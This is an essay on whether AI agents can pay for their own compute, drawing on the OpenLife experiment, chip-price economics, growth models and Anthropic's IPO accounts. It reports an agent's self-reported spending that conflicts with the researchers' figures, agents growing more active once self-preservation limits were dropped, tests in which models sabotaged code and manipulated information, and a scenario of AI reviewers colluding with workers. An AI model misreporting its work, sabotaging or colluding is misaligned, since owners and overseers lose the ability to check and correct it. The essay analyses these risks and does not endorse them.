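Several projects have built agents that stop running when their money runs out. Conway Research presents one of these, *Automaton*, as the first AI that can earn its own existence and replicate without needing a human. On its first run, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet and follows an opening instruction from its creator. It buys servers and model calls from Conway Cloud with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value. A successful automaton can rent a server for a "child", put money in the child's wallet and write its opening instruction.

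When its balance falls, the program switches to a cheaper model, runs less often and drops tasks it doesn't need. This makes sense if earnings fall by less than costs. A copy that earns $1.80 an hour and costs $2 an hour loses money, but it would make a profit on a model that costs 50 cents an hour if it still earned more than that. But a weaker model may earn nothing on work it can't finish, so the agent could lose its income when its balance is already low.

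As described, this design would reach level 4, but Conway Research gives no earnings figures to show whether any automaton has reached level 2. The software includes a command that lets the creator add funds, so an automaton that keeps running may be using its creator's money. Conway Research also sells the computing time, and it is paid the same whether the automaton earned the money or its creator supplied it.

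Conway says it has bought more servers to make room for more automatons. This is evidence of demand for running automatons, but the money to run them need not come from their profits. Public blockchain records could help an auditor trace who paid each automaton's wallet, though a creator could pose as a customer by paying from a second wallet.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, is an early example of an agent with its own wallet. Qu and colleagues find that most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically meme coins, which are crypto tokens that people buy mainly because of the attention around them. Buyers are mostly betting that the price will rise, not paying for work, so the proceeds are closer to seed money than to revenue, and the agent can't count on raising the same amount again.

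How long an agent has been running is a poor measure of whether it earns enough to cover its costs, because one large windfall can keep a cheap agent running for decades.

### Six agents and a $5 sale

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of AI agents trying to fund themselves. The researchers gave six agents $600 each and connected them to the internet, with no assigned task and no further money unless they earned it. The agents ran on several models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, and had long-term memory, tools and a record of their remaining budget. People created accounts for them and repaired faults but did not direct their daily activity.

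None of the six agents earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day each, which came to more than $3,000 across the group by mid-June. That month, an agent called sami sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5, a third of its daily allowance. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first income any of the agents earned outside a task the researchers had assigned.

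Sami's own figures differ. Writing as samiopenlife in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the agent reported one $50 payment, for building a bot for a client, and nothing since. Masumori and colleagues don't count that payment, perhaps because it came from an assigned task. The spending figure is harder to reconcile. The $2,370 is 79 days multiplied by a budget of $30 a day, while $600 followed by $15 a day would come to roughly $1,100. Nobody has audited either account, and a language model's summary of its own finances deserves some suspicion. In both accounts, though, income was tiny, and $50 would cover less than 5% of even the lower spending total.

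Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* tells a more cheerful version of the story, in which five of the agents ran out of money and shut down, while sami survived by looking for paid work and selling books. Enterprise DNA took this from a single thread on X and warned its readers to be careful with the details. In Masumori and colleagues' account, sami ran out of money like the others and lived on the same allowance. Their account stops in mid-June, so sami could have earned more afterwards, but it did not fund itself in the first twelve weeks.

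### Why the agents couldn't pay their way

Early in the experiment, the software woke sami every five minutes, dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time. Most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep without doing anything useful. A hundred copies with the same fault would have wasted a hundred times as much. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agent set it. An estimate of running costs could easily omit these wake-ups because none was a failed attempt at a job.

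Agents that hold money can also lose it to fraud, which Qu and colleagues do not list as a separate cost. An agent called liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking the sender. No serious harm followed, and the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact. One of them later exposed a fake job marketplace, and the others received a warning. Such checks use inference, so they add to the cost of every job.

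The agents still earned too little to keep themselves running after they became more active, so a lack of initiative doesn't explain their low earnings. The software originally came with instructions not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then did much more without prompting, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The researchers made several changes during the run, however, and can't say how much this one contributed to the increase in activity.

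Masumori and colleagues blame two weaknesses. The agents weren't yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work, and although they competently solved problems they were given, they were much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure this second skill, since every project in it comes with a client and a brief. The researchers suggest having one layer of the system choose goals and give concrete tasks to another.

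The other cause was that the internet is built for human users, with phone checks, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) and unreliable logins. By samiopenlife's account, one blogging site banned the agent after about 30 days, another suspended it, and a third limited how often it could post. One job market for AI agents rejected all its bids, and another never produced any work. All five channels failed within 40 days.

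A better model might have chosen its platforms more carefully or won some of those bids. Extra copies would have faced the same bans and lack of customers, and each would have needed another $15 a day.

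## What happens to the loop when many agents run it at once?

Sami's $15 a day was too little to change what anyone else paid for compute or earned from essays. A million agents that all tried to expand would change both. Their copies would compete for the same work, lowering the pay per copy, and the agents would bid for the same chips, raising the cost of running each copy. An agent that plans its growth at today's prices will plan too many copies if other agents are making the same plans.

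In the earlier profit model, N copies earn 10·N^0.8 dollars an hour and each costs $2 an hour to run. The agent does best with 1,024 copies and makes $512 an hour. Suppose other buyers bid up chip time until a copy costs $4. Another copy is now worth adding only while 8/N^0.2 is more than 4, and that stops at N = 32. The 32 copies earn $160 an hour and cost $128, which leaves $32. If competition also halves the pay for the work, so that the 10 in the formula becomes 5, almost nothing remains:

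| Pay for the work | Hourly cost of a copy | Best number of copies | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | $2 | 1,024 | $512 |
| As before | $4 | 32 | $32 |
| Halved | $2 | 32 | $16 |
| Halved | $4 | 1 | $1 |

The drop is so steep because the exponent is high. At 0.8, most of the 1,024 copies were earning only slightly more than they cost, so nearly all of them lose money when the chip price doubles. At an exponent of 0.5, the same doubling would leave a quarter of the copies. A rise in the price of compute therefore most affects the agents that can use the most copies.

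A shortage of chips could produce this $4 price. Suppose 1,000 identical agents each want 1,024 copies, about a million in all, but there are only enough chips to run 32,000. Sellers can raise the price until the agents want only 32,000 copies in total, which happens at $4. New agents would also keep appearing as long as existing ones made a profit, since starting one takes little more than software and money for chips. Each new agent would push pay down or costs up a little further.

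### Pay that follows the price of computers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out how far this could go in a whole economy. His simplest model is a standard one from growth economics with a single change, which is that machines can count as workers:

output = technology × labour^α × capital^β × ordinary computers^γ

labour = people + machines that can do people's jobs

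While a machine worker costs more than it could earn, nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with the economy. Once a machine worker can earn more than it costs, investors keep adding them until the last one only just repays its price. From then on, the wage for any job a machine can do depends on what machines cost:

yearly wage = price of a machine × (interest rate + rate at which the price is falling)

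The second term accounts for the money an investor loses as the machine's price drops. Suppose a machine costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. The machine then has to earn about $4,000 a year. If the job pays $50,000, investors add machines until it pays $4,000, and a person who does the same job gets $4,000 too. Two years later, the machine costs $5,000 and the job pays $2,000.

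Hanson calls this result Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population grows until wages barely support it. Human populations take decades to double, but with the numbers Hanson considers conservative, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. Economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, so output doubles only about every 18 months, and output per worker keeps falling. People could still become much richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, because their income would come from owning machines rather than working.

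The model assumes that investors can build machines instantly, that machines never wear out, and that computer prices keep falling however many machines people buy. The last assumption leaves out one of the two squeezes, because machines compete for jobs but demand for them never raises hardware prices.

### Could the agents save anything?

If pay falls to running costs, an agent breaks even and has nothing left to reinvest. Some people conclude that AIs would never save, because they would spend all their wages renting the compute they run on. Others reply that the same reasoning would prove that companies can't grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their expenses. But some companies have an edge, such as lower costs at larger scale or a product that becomes more useful as more people join, so they earn more than their costs and invest the difference.

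The two sides are mostly describing different agents. Competition sets pay near the running costs of the least efficient agents still worth running. If a typical copy costs $2 an hour to run and its work pays $2.02, it must work 100 hours to pay for one hour of a second copy. An agent whose software does the same work with half the chip time makes a profit of more than a dollar an hour from each copy, and it can grow quickly until its rivals discover the same method or its own copies crowd the market. Even people who expect AIs to save very little accept that AIs' pay probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs. But an agent that runs a publicly available model with software anyone can write would earn little more than it costs to run.

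### Patel's case for expensive compute

In 2026 the price of computing time rose, and Patel argued in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast that it could rise much further. The spot price, which is what buyers pay without a long contract, had gone up by more than 40% since February. He estimated that AI computing capacity grows about threefold a year and split that growth into three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (production taken from other devices) ≈ 3

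The third factor will run out first. Patel expected AI chips to go from 60% to 86% of the output of one leading manufacturing process by the end of 2027, leaving little more capacity to take from phones and laptops. Together, the other two factors give growth of about 1.7-fold a year.

Each chip becomes more valuable as models improve. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries. That was 15 times the spot price when Patel wrote.

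His argument and Hanson's both assume that if a chip can do a job, renting it should cost about as much as the job pays, because otherwise somebody could profit from the difference. In Hanson's model, pay falls to the cost of a machine because manufacturers can supply any number of them, while in Patel's essay, chips are scarce, so rents rise towards the pay. In either case, an agent that rents its chips and has no advantage over other agents has nothing left after paying the rent.

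The 15-fold figure depends on engineers' pay staying high after millions of artificial engineers arrive. Patel defends this assumption by citing the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Economists generally think that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because more skilled people also bring more specialisation and invention. Patel isn't sure this holds for such a large and sudden increase. A reader replied under the essay that $250,000 might be right for the first engineers a model replaces but could fall to $50,000 once coding agents had taken over.

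Patel also worries that he is repeating the biologist Paul Ehrlich's mistake. Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the decade to 1990, and lost because high prices led people to find new supplies and substitutes. Patel guesses that chips are different, since their supply responds more slowly and they have fewer substitutes. He still expects compute to become cheap eventually, when robots can turn sand and copper into computers.

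### What chip prices did next

GPU rental prices kept rising for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March, and that no chips of any type were available to rent by the hour. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* later reported increases since January of 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent, although old chips normally lose value.

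The level of these prices is less certain than their direction. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October buyers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a rent of $250,000 a year per chip would be about ten times the going rate, not 15 times.

Prices then dropped in November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* put the rent of Nvidia's B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 after the fall, compared with $4.55 a year earlier. New US export rules had left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. In NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), an account of that report, an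 executive says multiyear rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40% within weeks. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers.

The B300 still cost 58% more than it had a year before, and a change in export rules is weak evidence about global demand for compute. The executive's figure would seriously weaken the scarcity argument if it applied to the whole market, but that is hard to check because most long contracts are private. The episode does show that rents can fall quickly when even a modest amount of capacity loses its customers.

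Higher chip rents also don't necessarily make a copy more expensive. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, token prices fell by nearly 60% between May and November, while some customers renewed multiyear rentals of older chips at up to twice their original rate. Both can happen if each chip produces more tokens. For example, if the rent doubles and the chip's output rises fivefold, a token costs 60% less. An agent that pays per call may therefore have been able to afford more copies in November than in May. Its competitors may have been able to as well, which tends to lower what customers pay for the work.

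### Mirrors, memory and turbines

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of SemiAnalysis, why more money isn't going into chip factories, given the potential revenue. He roughly estimated that $6 billion invested in a factory lets it produce a gigawatt's worth of AI chips every year, and that each gigawatt can bring an AI company tens of billions of dollars a year.

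Dylan Patel agreed that somebody eventually will, but said the demand signal takes years to reach the far end of the supply chain. Advanced chips are made with machines that print tiny patterns using extreme ultraviolet light, and the German company Zeiss makes the very precise mirrors these machines need. Zeiss is now preparing to supply mirrors for about 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, which is more than it thought necessary earlier in 2026 but less than Patel thinks AI companies' spending would justify. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. Computing power grows faster than these gigawatt figures because new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation.

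Memory chips are also scarce. The newsletter *Charts of the Week* reported that monthly contract prices for DRAM, the working memory that AI chips rely on, had more than tripled by March. Data centres also need electricity, often from gas turbines, and Blockworks' *Friday charts* reports that turbine makers are fully booked until at least 2030. An extra dollar spent on chips achieves little if there is no memory or power for them, so the industry as a whole faces diminishing returns in production. No single agent can remove this limit by reinvesting, however well its own business is doing.

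### Machines that build machines

An economy could remove these shortages if AI systems and robots did all the work of making mirrors, turbines and factories. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the case for "explosive growth", in which world output grows by more than 30% a year.

The argument starts from the fact that investment can add machines but not people. If a country doubles its machines and keeps the same workers, output less than doubles. When money can also buy AI workers, investment can double both, and the extra output can pay for the next doubling. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model this is enough for explosive growth, even without any new technology, if AI workers are cheap:

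cost of the hardware for one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output saved)^(10/7)

The cost estimate of about $15,000 comes from the prices of AI chips and a guess at how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, saving 20% of output is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. But the brain might do ten times as much computation as that guess, in which case the cost would be $150,000 and the world would have to save everything it produces.

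Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they ignored how demand would affect the price of compute, the effect at the centre of Patel's essay. If chips became 15 times more expensive, an AI worker would cost $225,000 and no savings rate would be high enough. But Erdil and Besiroglu also expected hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, so a worker that is too expensive now might be affordable in a decade. The disagreement is about how fast money can turn into new chips.

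More AI workers can also do research that finds better ways to produce things, which strengthens the case. With this research included, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate if a 1% increase in everything investment can buy raised output by at least about 0.68%, even though new ideas get harder to find.

Physical limits must stop this at some point, but Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that they would do so early enough to prevent explosive growth. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and much more solar energy reaches the planet than people use. Output could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold even if people used land and energy no more efficiently than now. At 30% a year, that would take almost 18 years. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive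 growth this century at about even.

Time may be a tighter limit than land or sunlight. Factories and power plants would also have to grow by about 30% a year, and the fastest growth Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China's, at around 10% a year over long periods and 15% in its best years. They don't consider it implausible that this best rate could double when AI can help with construction. The waiting list for turbines suggests that the rate won't double while people still do most of the building.

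Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, is more confident. He calculates that capturing 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the earth would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could run the equivalent of 50,000 minds for every person alive. Shulman argues that building this much is possible because humanity has already done something similar, growing from about ten million people with stone axes to eight billion with power plants. The number of builders grew along with the number of things to build.

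Shulman argues that decades of faster computers haven't sped up economic growth because computers have been able to do only a small part of the world's work. Machines now do billions of times more arithmetic than human clerks once did, but nobody pays billions of times the clerks' wages for it, because the other jobs that arithmetic supports didn't grow at the same rate. Historically, he says, each doubling of the world's compute brought only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.2 in the profit model, far below the 0.8 meant to describe a single agent. Shulman expects the exponent to rise to 1 or more as AI becomes able to do every kind of work. Doubling a country's population can double its output, because the newcomers are also each other's suppliers and customers, and he thinks the same would be true of AI workers.

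Demand might still not keep up with all this output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that supplying the same number of people with far more may be harder than supplying a larger population. But they argue that output would rise enormously if everyone lived as well as the richest people in their own country, which needs no new inventions. Companies can also use output to expand production rather than sell it to consumers, as when they use steel to build more steelworks.

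Some people may insist on human service, such as a nanny. Shulman doubts that many parents would pay for a nanny who is worse than a robot, because when incomes are roughly equal, an hour of childcare costs a parent about what they earn in an hour. Hanson found that a small set of jobs reserved for humans would slow growth without stopping it. If those jobs earned at least 5% of all income, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages would keep rising.

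These arguments are about the whole economy, and an individual agent could do badly under any of them. In Hanson's model, for example, the economy grows ten times faster than before while the pay of each machine worker halves every two years.

### Who gains from a shortage

While compute stays scarce, its owners can charge more for it. Ordinary compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year for each megawatt of chips, according to Dylan Patel, but SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million. Google's contract is reportedly $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price. SpaceX could charge this much because it had built its data centres before finding customers. Most cloud companies need a signed contract before a bank will lend them the money to build, so they have already agreed on a price when the shortage arrives.

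The owner of the chips may have to share the gain with its own suppliers. Dylan Patel says memory makers earned almost nothing from AI in 2023 and now capture much more of the value than TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips. The gain can also disappear. NOWnews reports that SpaceX's quoted spot prices fell by about 30% in the autumn, and that its customers can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period.

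Patel thinks the companies with the best models will gain too, through the Alchian–Allen effect. Suppose two models each need one chip-hour for a job, and their owners charge $1 and $3 on top. When a chip-hour costs $2, the job costs $3 with the cheap model and $5 with the good one, so the good model is 67% more expensive. When a chip-hour costs $20, the totals are $21 and $23, and the good model is only 10% more expensive. If the cheap model needs two chip-hours instead of one, the job costs $41 with it, and nobody should use it. Expensive compute would also price out work that earns little per chip-hour. Patel's example is short-form video, and sami's essays would probably be priced out too.

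Dylan Patel believes that most of the value of AI has so far gone to customers rather than to either group, because customers often earn far more with a model than they pay for it. His example is Jane Street, a firm that uses models to make money trading in financial markets. Customers could keep getting most of the value even during a chip shortage if several companies offer similar models and compete on price.

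A self-funding AI agent could try to profit from the shortage by reselling compute as its first business. Dylan Patel says almost anyone can rent chips at $10 million to $15 million a megawatt, download the open-weight model Kimi and earn more than the rent by selling its answers, and that current AI models can help set this up. He adds that the people already doing this have begun to push rents up. An agent that joined them would compete with them to rent the same chips and sell the same model's answers.

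## Can people and companies run the same loop with AI they own?

An agent that rents chips to resell Kimi's answers competes mostly with people. A billionaire can rent the same chips, run the same model and spend the profit on more chips. The copies do the work, so her waking hours don't limit how many she can run. She can also sign contracts, borrow from a bank and own a data centre, which an agent cannot do by itself. If money lets an agent expand, it should let her expand too, so the important divide may be between those who own AI systems and those who don't, rather than between humans and machines.

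### Talent that money can copy

Today, money often fails to buy the best people. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, when he had about $4.7 billion. SpaceX started two years later and had much less funding for most of its history. Blue Origin grew to nearly as many employees, but SpaceX has achieved far more.

An owner who wants better engineers has to recognise them, which is hard unless she is a good engineer herself. Outstanding people are also rare, and the ones she finds may care more about their own aims than about her money. For example, a mathematician may turn down a well-paid job because he finds the problems ugly.

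AI that could do nearly all paid work would weaken these obstacles. The best AI system might still be hard to identify, but once someone finds an excellent one, anyone with enough money can run it. Developers also train models to do what customers ask, so a copy that is very good at mathematics will check accounting software all day if a customer asks it to. An investment fund could finance hundreds of companies run by AI without looking for human founders.

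On this argument, capital will matter more than ever. People who start without money have usually risen through their own work, and they would lose that route if AI did the work better. People who already had money could turn it directly into labour. Even if governments paid everyone a comfortable income, the same people would still own the chips.

Blue Origin is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Bezos was also running Amazon for most of those years. The company may have lacked his attention as much as it lacked talent. Also, if every rich person can run the same brilliant AI engineer, it gives none of them an edge. They could all build more rockets, but competition could leave them with little profit.

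The argument also depends on developers selling their best models. Dylan Patel suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if AI research speeds up, a company might keep its best model to itself for six months. A billionaire who could rent only an older model would then run a slower loop than the company that holds the new model's weights.

### The loop at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues considered it self-evident that the loop runs inside AI companies. Anthropic provided much better evidence in October 2026, when it published its accounts before selling shares to the public. The table uses the company's own figures, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The first-quarter row shows the half-year totals minus the second-quarter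 figures.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 | −$2.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |

In a year, Anthropic went from earning 50 cents for each dollar it spent on compute to earning more than $2. That spending covers both training and serving customers. Dylan Patel estimates that AI companies use about 40% of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. If that holds for Anthropic, it earned its $11.6 billion of second-quarter revenue by spending about $2.2 billion on compute to serve customers, or roughly $5 per dollar. This fits his separate estimate that $10 spent on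 serving customers can bring Anthropic $50, which it can then spend on training. But salaries and other costs took about $5 billion of the quarter's revenue.

One customer's records show where some of this revenue came from. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that let its developers use AI without a spending limit. Average monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The share of code changes written by AI climbed fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This is consistent with better models bringing in more money, but the study couldn't separate the effect of new models from the developers' growing experience.

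Anthropic's revenue grew to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, but its operating profit turned into a loss of $567 million (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slower revenue growth partly on customers liking Anthropic's models less than OpenAI's. If he is right, the money a company earns from a better model depends on how good its rivals' models are. Dylan Patel suggests that revenue might also lag behind compute because AI companies are moving a growing share of their chips from serving customers to research. They would then be choosing to earn less now in the hope of earning more later. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

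### Customers' money and investors' money

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered half of its compute bill, and investors paid for the rest. A year later, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. It still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but this was mostly an accounting charge, because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. Anthropic also paid its staff partly in shares, which saves cash but reduces the existing owners' stakes.

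Investors funded the start of Anthropic's loop, but customers have paid for most of it since. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion of their money. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone was more than $33 billion.

Anthropic needs the rest of the investors' money for what it has promised to buy. According to The Tech Portal, it has agreed to buy or lease about $895 billion of equipment and services, almost all for computing power, and must pay $69.8 billion of this within a year. If sales stayed at the third quarter's level, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, which would not cover these payments, let alone salaries.

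Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic is due to pay one supplier, SpaceX, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed capacity. Tully found that 70% of the value of Anthropic's seven largest infrastructure deals is non-cancellable, so, unlike an agent that rents a server by the hour, Anthropic often can't stop paying when work dries up.

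Anthropic raised another $79.4 billion in its November share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A group that included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia also invested $26 billion privately. These companies sell computing power or chips, so some of their investment will probably return to them as sales. Anthropic's current spending may be close to paying for itself, but its plans for the next few years depend on revenue continuing to grow fast.

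OpenAI has postponed its own share sale until 2027, so its figures come from press reports and analysts. Your AI Reference (2026), a minor news site, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts of compute, and that both it and Anthropic will end the year with more than 5. He says OpenAI once lost money on every GPT-4 answer, even before training costs, but that its newer GPT-5.6 earns well over the cost of the chips it runs on. He thought OpenAI might make its first profit in the third quarter, but no published accounts confirm this.

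### Who owns what an agent earns

Claude does much of the work that Anthropic's customers pay for, but it owns none of the revenue. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own property or be a party to a contract. An agent's earnings normally belong to the person or company that operates it, subject to their agreements with others. A customer who builds an app with Claude pays Anthropic for the tokens and keeps what the app earns.

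A cryptocurrency wallet can separate control from ownership. If an agent has the only copy of the key, its operator may legally own the money but be unable to spend it. The operator may also owe tax on the money or have to pay for damage the agent causes. If nobody can find the operator, it may be unclear who owns the money. Some legal scholars have suggested that a company's founding agreement could require the company to follow a program's decisions. The company would still legally own the money, and the idea is largely untested.

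At Anthropic, people decide whether revenue goes back into compute. Anyone can now buy a share and own a small part of this loop, but public shareholders can't outvote the seven co-founders, who together control 50.1% of the votes. A trust elects four of the seven directors.

The people in charge can also stop the loop. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the share sale to take as long as safety required. But a company that stops risks falling behind rivals that continue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

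Suppliers also have some power over the loop. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic-SpaceX compute deal shows how tokens are taking over the economy*, notes that Elon Musk reserved the right to withdraw SpaceX's chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can therefore lose rented compute, much as a small agent can.

For now, people and companies run the loop far better than agents do on their own. Anthropic earned billions in the months when sami sold $5 worth of essays. Human owners can use the law, the banks and the stock market. Their disadvantage is that somebody has to tell the copies what to do and check whether they did it.

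### More code than people can review

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. The study followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

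The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, so the company reached its target. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. The gain was about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and it grew with use. It was also much larger in newer parts of the code than in older ones. The typical pull request got longer, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more requests.

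Between July 2025 and April 2026, each developer's monthly output rose by about 18 pull requests, while monthly spending on Claude Code rose by $814. That is about $45 for each extra request, not counting other tools or people's time. By comparison, if an engineer costs $15,000 a month, her 26 pull requests in July 2025 would have cost nearly $600 each. Even if AI caused only half of the increase, the added Claude Code spending would come to about $90 for each extra request it produced.

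The company was much shorter on reviewers. The number of pull requests more than tripled from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

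In the same period, the share of requests that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The code did not obviously get worse. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. Those measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. This was also a single company with generous budgets and enthusiastic managers, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

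Human review appears to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Among contributors who run many agents at once, a second person reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes, compared with the usual 80%. AI explains at most part of this gap, because the group's rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without any explicit review.

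### Managers who know more than the owner

A code reviewer can usually follow the change she is reviewing, but the owner of a firm like the one Patel imagines, where AIs also do the managing, would be much further from the work. Suppose 1,000 copies each make 100 decisions a day, and one decision in 10,000 is seriously bad, so the firm makes ten bad decisions a day. An owner who reads 100 randomly chosen decisions a day would find a bad one about every 100 days, and in that time the firm would make about 1,000 of them.

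She also has to recognise the bad decision when she reads it. An AI manager that has read every contract and every line of code can give her a reason for anything it does, and she may need to know nearly as much as the AI does to see a flaw in it. This is a severe form of the principal-agent problem. It arises even when the manager is honest, because a one-page summary of 100,000 decisions has to leave out almost everything.

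She could ignore the reasons and judge the managers by results, as shareholders do now. But profits arrive late and depend partly on luck. A manager that stops maintaining the machines will look excellent for a year or two.

An owner also can't be sure that her AI is honest. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that AI systems in Anthropic's controlled tests have sabotaged code, assisted with fraud and manipulated information. Anthropic also warns investors that its models may improve faster than its safety measures as it uses AI to speed up its research. An owner who slows the work down until she understands it may lose customers to faster competitors.

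### Letting AI do the checking

An owner can reply that she doesn't need to check the work herself. If AI labour is cheap, she can buy reviewers as well as workers, as the software company did, and check the reviewers herself. She could, for example, hide 100 known faults in the work and count how many they find. Checking can also be easier than doing the work, as it is for programs that come with good tests.

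This works only if the reviewers catch what the workers miss. Suppose 500 of 10,000 changes contain a fault, and each reviewer catches 90% of the faults it sees. Two reviewers in a row leave five faults. But if 100 of the 500 are of a kind the model never detects, two reviewers leave 104, and a third still leaves about 100. The Bun port had two reviewers for each author, and 19 known errors still got through. Reviewer models from a different company may help, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes.

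The hidden faults test reviewers well only if they resemble real ones, and the owner may not know enough to invent realistic faults. If an AI invents them, it may leave out the kind of fault that no copy recognises. She also has to assume the reviewers are on her side. A reviewer that shares the workers' goals could catch all the faults she plants and still pass work that serves those goals instead of hers.

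A self-funding agent would have some of the same trouble, because its copies would share its blind spots. But as its budget grows, it can add reviewers as fast as it adds workers. A human owner can do the same if she lets AI reviewers approve work she doesn't understand. Her fortune may then grow as fast as the agent's, but she will know little more about how it is made than a small shareholder would.

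## Does a loop that pays give an AI agent reason to keep accumulating?

A shareholder whose fortune grows without her help can still decide that she has enough, since another million may hardly change her life. She may also carry on because she enjoys being richer than her relatives. An AI agent that controlled its own money would have no relatives to compare itself with. If it can turn money into copies or a better model, it could use more money, but that doesn't mean it wants more, just as a diesel generator can burn all the fuel it is given without wanting any.

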